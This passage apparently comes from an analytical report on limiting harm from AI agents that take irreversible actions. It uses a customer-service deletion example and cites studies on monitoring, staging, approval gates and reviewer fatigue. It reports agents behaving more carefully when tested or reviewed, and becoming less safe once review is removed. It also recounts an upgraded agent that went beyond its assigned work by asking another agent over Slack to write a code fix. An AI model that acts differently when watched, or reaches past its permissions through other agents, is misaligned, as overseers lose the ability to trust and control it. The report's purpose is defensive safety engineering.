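The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure as a real deletion. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If only the company's simulated customers write clear requests, 300,000 deletions without a failure would support a claim only about clear requests. Even a representative sample goes out of date when the company wins a large client or merges two databases.

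The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the company gets its 300,000 deletions by running each of 1,000 requests 300 times. If failure depends mostly on the request, the company has tested only about 1,000 situations, and the bound is closer to 3 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100,000. Repeating a request helps measure how risky that request is, but it can't show how many risky requests are missing from the test.

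An agent may also take more care when it suspects it is being tested. If it does, more trials of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether models recognized well-known incidents from their training data. They showed three models how each replication began, and the models could identify the incident behind only 12 of the 108. The tested agents repeated the harm in seven of those 12 and in 48 of the other 96, so recognizing an incident didn't obviously make them more careful. This is somewhat reassuring about these tests, but a model can suspect that it is being tested without identifying the incident behind the test.

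The company can reduce all of these problems by running the agent on live requests and holding each deletion until staff have compared the account it chose with the right one. The agent then works with real customers and records. This still yields only 5,000 deletions a year, so it would work best alongside the simulation, which can supply many more. The live comparison would also show whether the simulation resembles real work.

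### Counting near misses after release

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues include testing before release, monitoring systems in operation and investigating incidents as parts of oversight. The company's monitoring has to reveal a problem before the first $2 million loss, so it can't rely on counting losses.

It can instead count near misses, which are errors that would have caused harm if a check, a person or luck hadn't prevented it. Under the rule against deleting large clients' accounts, the system refuses and records every attempt. Staff can then check whether the agent had been asked to delete that account or had picked it by mistake. Each mistaken attempt counts as a near miss, because the deletion would have been catastrophic if the system had allowed it.

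One mistaken attempt in the first year would be strong evidence against lifting the rule, but a year without one would be only weak evidence for lifting it. If the agent met the limit of 1 in 100,000, it would have about a 5% chance of making a mistaken attempt in a year. At its present rate of 1 in 5,000, the chance is 63%.

The company can detect a change in the agent's reliability sooner by tracking more common errors. The agent picks a wrong account about 50 times a year, or about four times a month. If that rate hasn't changed, the chance of ten or more such errors in a given month is only about 1%. However, the company shouldn't assume that catastrophic errors rise and fall with ordinary ones. Version B could eliminate nearly all the $10 errors and still make the $2 million one. The near misses most worth watching share a cause with the loss the company fears, such as two customers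 having similar names.

Jones and colleagues suggest that the developer track the highest elicitation probability among real requests and use it to forecast how much longer the system can run at low risk. The developer can do this even if no error has occurred. If the company reran a sample of each week's deletion requests in its simulation, it could notice a request that fails in 5% of runs even though the live run went well.

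The company should decide in advance what will make it stop, because a manager who has just seen a near miss can always find a reason to call it an exception. For example, it could adopt these rules:

- One mistaken attempt on a large client's account suspends all deletions until staff find the cause.
- Ten wrong accounts in a month suspend deletions and trigger a check of the previous 30 days' deletions, while an administrator can still restore the accounts.
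- Any deletion missing from the log suspends the agent, because the counts are no longer reliable.

An agent that meets the limit will trigger the first rule by chance about once in 20 years, which is an acceptable rate of false alarms for catching a bad agent early. The company also needs a way to carry out the rules quickly. Clinton recommends having three options ready: switching off every connection, removing access from particular groups, and disabling only the actions that change data in one system. The third option would let the customer-service agent keep answering questions while staff investigate its deletions.

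### Grading again after a change

The incident-response agent that Anthropic judged to have a small blast radius shows why monitoring has to continue. In November 2025, the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5. According to Clinton, only the model changed, and the agent kept the same tools, permissions and instructions.

Immediately afterwards, the agent did something new during an incident. It had already found the cause in an error report, and the person responsible hadn't arrived. Logs of its reasoning show that it judged its assigned work finished and considered whether it could fix the problem. It couldn't change code, so it used Slack to ask another agent that could. That agent wrote a fix, which a person reviewed before it went into production.

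The result was useful, and Anthropic now uses this kind of cooperation regularly. Clinton judges that the worst outcome was a code change that contained a line from the production logs. But nobody could have predicted the behavior from clean trials with the old model, however many they ran, because the old model had never shown it. The damage stayed limited because staff could see Slack and a person still had to approve the code.

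The episode is one reason Clinton advises limiting an agent's access instead of relying on the current model's limitations. The company should therefore look for grades that depend on such limitations. If it graded a tool as harmless because the agent had never worked out how to combine it with email, that grade may be wrong after the model is upgraded.

| What changes | What the company should redo |
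|---|---|
| The model or its instructions | Start the count of clean trials again, rerun the tests, and check which grades assumed that the agent wouldn't try something |
| A tool or permission, including another agent it can contact | Grade the new calls and their combinations with existing ones |
| The number of deletions | Recalculate the permitted rate per deletion |
| Backups or staffing | Check whether anyone can still undo a mistake in time |

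Restarting the count for each new model makes the 60-year figure even harder to reach. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 models in July. A company that moved from one to the other would have used GPT-5.5 for about three months and recorded about 1,250 deletions. Even if none of them failed, the company could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 400.

Repeating the tests needn't be expensive. Wang and colleagues put the cost of testing a model on their replications at $0.54 to $47. When they tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it did no harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had. But they could use only 63 of the 108 replications, because a safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error excluded 15. A company that reruns its tests should check how many gave usable results before it compares the totals.

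Staff can also introduce the new model gradually. According to Clinton, Anthropic usually enables an agent for a small group, watches its activity and then expands access. This limits the harm from common new mistakes, but a small group will generate too few deletions to reveal a rare mistake.

### Why an error budget doesn't suit irreversible errors

Teams that run online services often use an error budget, the amount of failure they allow in a given period. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes a month. While some of that downtime remains, the team can release new features and accept a few faults. Once it is used up, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability.

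The same approach suits mistaken refunds, which happen often enough to measure and are small enough to write off. The company expects to lose $40,000 a year on them, so it could allow $10,000 a quarter. If the agent loses $8,000 in the first month, managers have time to respond and can decide whether its speed is worth the money.

For catastrophic deletions, the budget would be 0.05 losses a year. None of it would be used until the first loss, which would use up 20 years' allowance at once. After 19 years without a loss, a manager might think the company could safely relax its checks, even though the next deletion would be no safer than before. ALARP also requires the company to keep reducing the risk below the limit, so the company can't treat unused budget as permission to take more risk.

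Some errors happen often enough to track but are still unsuitable for an error budget. If an agent sends one customer's details to another about 50 times a year, staff can notice a change in the rate within a few months, and the company can set a number that triggers an investigation. But if it has counted only 30 disclosures by December, it shouldn't drop a check on the grounds that 20 more would be acceptable. Each disclosure could harm the customer whose details were sent, and nobody could make the recipient forget them.

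## Redesigning the deployment so that less reliability is needed

The company can't wait 60 years to confirm that its agent's rate of catastrophic deletions is below 1 in 100,000. It can instead change what happens after the agent makes a mistake, so that a less reliable agent is good enough.

| Change | What it helps against | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage changes until someone commits them | Wrong edits and deletions in the company's own systems | Time to review the changes | The reviewer commits a harmful change |
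| Take a snapshot before each step | Damage that someone notices later | Storage and rehearsed restorations | Restoring the snapshot erases later work |
| Delay sending or deletion | Mistakes that someone notices during the delay | Customers wait | The delay is shorter than the time it takes to notice |
| Save a draft instead of sending | Disclosures and wrong messages | Staff time for every draft | Staff send drafts without reading them |
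| Add an approval gate | Risky calls that a rule can pick out in advance | Interruptions | The reviewer approves out of habit |
| Have the agent stop when it lacks information | Guesses about which account or amount is meant | More questions and unfinished tasks | The agent doesn't notice that anything is missing |

### Staging and snapshots

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between a coding agent and a computer's real files. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had taken effect, so it can keep working. Afterwards the user gets a list of everything the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to commit the changes, which the agent can't do itself.

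YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent sees a deletion it didn't expect, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. The abandoned changes stay in the record, so the user can still find out what went wrong.

The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 without being told to look for it. In the other three, it took the damage for normal behavior. For example, when a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, Claude Code mentioned the deletion but treated it as part of the job. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one project, by asking the user first.

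The real files survived in all 11 projects because the changes had not yet been accepted or rejected. But no user reviewed them in the test, and someone in a hurry might have accepted the same three changes that Claude accepted. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task because changes inside the project no longer needed permission. Without YoloFS, OpenAI's Codex succeeded 100% of the time and also interrupted the user 0.4 times per task. A program answered "allow" to every request, so these tests don't measure how well people respond.

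YoloFS can't undo an agent reading a password, so it asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. It also can't control what leaves the computer. The customer-service company could stage edits to its own records in a similar way, but it needs a different safeguard for emails.

### Holding back emails and deletions

*Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, saves the state of a system before any destructive action, but offers recovery only inside systems that the owner controls. *Cordon* (2026) adds a way to handle effects outside those systems by holding them until the whole task has passed its checks, then releasing them together. If the customer-service agent's refund failed a check, the email telling the customer about it would never go out. Once an email has gone out, the owner can only record it or try to compensate for it.

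Such mechanisms are still uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state over time, and rollback of outside effects was even rarer.

Delaying an agent's actions is the simplest way to hold them back, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. The company's agent can send 100 emails an hour, and staff take up to 8 hours to stop a fault. Holding each email for an hour would reduce the number sent in the worst case only from 800 to 700. An 8-hour delay would stop them all, but it would make the agent useless for answering customers. Having the agent write drafts is better for email, because nothing goes out until a person sends it.

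Deletions can wait much longer. After the PocketOS incident, Railway chose a delay of 48 hours, and the customer-service company could choose 14 days. But a customer who wanted their account deleted would then have to wait two weeks, and the company would hold their data for longer than necessary.

### Searching for a way back before acting

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built to score reversibility, can also block calls while the agent works. It reads the current state of the database and searches its hand-written list for calls that would undo the proposed one. If it finds none that would undo it completely, or if those it finds score too low, it blocks the proposed call and sends a refusal.

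The researchers tried POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents' average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest scored lower. For the shop, five of the six models scored lower. POLAR often blocked the shop's returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but are what customers ask for.

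The search itself may not have produced the gains. In a separate test with one model on airline tasks, the researchers removed every usable reversal from the list, so POLAR blocked nearly all changes. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing changes may be enough to raise scores in this kind of test. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on an earlier version of the same benchmark.

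Kang and colleagues also point out that the score doesn't measure prevented harm, since nobody checked whether the blocked calls would have hurt anyone. A strict veto would be a poor choice for the customer-service company because it would block every email. The search would be more useful for deciding which calls to stage or send for approval.

### Which calls should wait for approval

The company could require approval before every call that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi compared this simple rule with their reversibility classes, using 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks. Of these runs, 949 contained a planted attack and 1,209 were harmless. The researchers marked each point in the recordings where a rule would have required approval.

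| Rule | Attack actions that would have needed approval | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity calls | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every call that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Use reversibility classes and watch for data leaving | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The classes catch 11 more attacks than the simple rule, with only nine more requests. But all 11 depend on how the researchers treated visits to web pages. They counted a visit as a possible leak once the agent had read data. When they counted visits as ordinary reading instead, the classes caught 18 of 29 attacks, the same as the simple rule. The stricter treatment is reasonable, but the comparison mostly tests that one choice.

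The replay only marks where an approval request would have appeared, so it doesn't show that the classes would have prevented any harm. Somebody might have approved the attack. After a refusal, the agent might have done something different, but the recording continues as before. The researchers also left out 18 of the 47 successful attacks because they couldn't tie them to a particular action.

They then tried replacing approval with an automatic backup for some additions to files. This removed 15 approval requests, but 14 of them were in runs with a planted attack. The backup would have let the company restore those files afterwards, but it saved reviewers almost no work.

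Either rule would require a lot of reviewing. The harmless runs averaged 1.57 requests each. At that rate, the company's 250,000 cases would produce about 394,000 requests a year. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two people's full-time work.

### How often reviewers miss the danger

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

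A better test of human approval is to insert a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

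Anthropic used these results to justify making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose. People guarding their own company's records might do better, but the decline over a session is worrying for any team that reviews hundreds of requests a day.

Evidence from real work also supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

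The automated check has weaknesses too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic advises against using the check to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

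Reviewers do better when they can see what a request will do. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers requests like this in one of four formats (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*).

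| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

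Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two formats could be due to chance. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one unsafe request in thousands.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action. The study also warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from fatigue or pressure to finish.

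Asking for approval less often could help, for instance by having people approve a plan instead of each step. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to approve a single step, which suggests they read plans more carefully. But a plan to "remove the duplicate account" may not specify which account the agent will pick, so the company would still need a check on the deletion itself.

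Letting people write rules in advance is less promising. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which took about 11 minutes. Those who decided on each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, but 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had requested. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked, and their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. The customer-service company should therefore settle as many calls as it can in advance, as it did with its prohibitions, and ask only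 about the few that need judgment.

Experienced users seem to shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and interrupting it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This can work for staged edits, because someone who steps in late can still discard them, but interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

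### Agents that stop when they are unsure

An agent that noticed an irreversible step and stopped on its own would leave less for reviewers to catch. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models do this, using 1,249 situations based on 157 recorded tasks. Each situation ends at a risky decision, where the model must write its next thought and action. The researchers changed one feature of a situation at a time, such as whether anyone could undo the action, how many people it would affect, or whether someone would review it first.

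The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of situations where they could do what the user asked without causing harm. They acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of situations where carrying out the request would itself cause the harm, so that they needed to ask, warn, refuse or suggest something else. General-purpose open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 58% to 83%.

These rates combine all the features, so they don't show how well models notice irreversibility in particular. When the request itself was harmful, models acted unsafely most often in situations that changed oversight (60% on average) or scale (57%), and less often in those that changed reversibility. Models whose reasoning discussed the risk generally acted more safely, but one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, still acted unsafely about half the time after describing what could go wrong.

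The result on oversight matters most for a company that plans to relax its checks. The researchers took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed the review that preceded the action, and the model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. If the customer-service company tests its agent with an approval gate and then drops the gate because the results are good, the agent may become less careful.

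The study is limited because it looks at a single decision instead of a whole task and uses other language models to judge the answers. In a validation sample, a panel of such judges agreed with people about safety 79% of the time.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that developers have taught agents to carry on regardless. Some tests of web agents, for example, give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They propose to pause an agent when it lacks something that the next call requires, whatever its own confidence. There are three such gaps:

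- The agent lacks a required detail, such as which of two accounts the customer means. It should ask for that detail.
- The agent can't confirm a fact it relies on, such as whether the last refund went through. It should run one check, then hand the case to a person if the answer is still unclear.
- Nobody has authorized this particular step. The agent should describe the consequences and ask for approval.

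In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. It scored 75% to 92% for usability in scenarios where the user had authorized the action. If that means it would stop 8% to 25% of the company's valid deletions, staff would handle 400 to 1,250 more deletions a year. At $3 each, these would cost at most $3,750, so the company can afford a cautious agent. The larger weakness is that roughly one hazardous action in ten still gets through. An agent that has confidently opened the wrong record may have every detail the call requires, so the software might not stop it.

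### New grades for email

Suppose the agent opens a customer's record and includes private details in 100,000 of the 250,000 emails it sends a year. It sends 50 of those 100,000 to the wrong person, or 1 in 2,000. The directors will tolerate at most 10 such disclosures a year, or 1 in 10,000, so the agent's error rate is five times too high.

The company changes its email system so that once the agent has opened a record, it can only send a fixed message that links to the customer's account page and contains no private details, or save a draft for staff to send. Fixed messages replace 80,000 of the emails, and 20,000 become drafts. The agent still writes the other 150,000 emails freely, because it has no record open and so no private details to disclose.

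| Design | Emails that can disclose private details | Mistakes that staff miss | Agent's permitted rate | Disclosures a year at the agent's present rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends everything | 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| Fixed messages only | 20,000 | 100% | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Fixed messages and drafts, staff catch half | 20,000 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Fixed messages and drafts, staff catch 13.6% | 20,000 | 86.4% | 1 in 1,728 | 8.6 |

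Sending a fixed message to the wrong person is still irreversible (R4), but its severity drops from Critical to Negligible because a stranger can't open the page behind the link. Saving a draft is restorable (R1). Sending the draft is still R4 and Critical, but a person now does it instead of the agent.

The fixed messages prevent 40 of the 50 disclosures without relying on staff to catch them. Even if staff were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the company would stay within its limit. Reading 20,000 drafts at 30 seconds each would take about 170 hours a year, compared with more than 800 hours for all 100,000.

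### New grades for deletion

The company replaces the agent's deletion tool with one that schedules the deletion for 14 days later. The account keeps working until then, and the agent can cancel the request. Staff check each scheduled account against the customer's original message, and the system notifies the account's owner, who can also cancel. Scheduling is therefore R1, except for the notice, which does little harm if it is mistaken. The final deletion is R3 for the next 30 days, while an administrator can restore the account, and R4 after that.

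The severity class stays Catastrophic, because the checks only make the loss less likely. The table shows the rate the agent would need if the company lifted its ban on large clients' accounts and kept its limit of one such loss in 20 years.

| Design | Severe errors that get through | Agent's permitted rate | Average time between losses at the agent's present rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 year |
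| Delay, staff miss 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 years |
| Delay, staff and owners each miss 10% independently | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 years |
| The same, but neither can catch 5% of the errors | 5.95% | 1 in 5,950 | 17 years |
| Delay, staff miss 86.4% and owners miss 10% | 8.64% | 1 in 8,640 | 12 years |

In the third row, the present agent, which fails once in 5,000 deletions, easily meets its requirement. The company could also test whether it does, because the test requires 3,000 deletions without a severe error, which would take about seven months instead of 60 years. The agent would have a 55% chance of passing.

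This margin disappears easily, as the last two rows show. The agent narrowly fails if one error in 20 escapes both checks, perhaps because the client's contact left and nobody updated the record. It also fails if staff approve almost everything. The company would have to test both checks with planted errors before relying on the third row.

Lifting the ban would save little, because staff already handle large clients' deletions for about $1,150 a year. The company is better off keeping the ban and using the delay for the other 4,950 deletions. About 49 of those target the wrong account each year. If staff and owners each miss one in ten of these errors, a wrong account is deleted about once every two years, and an administrator still has 30 days to restore it.
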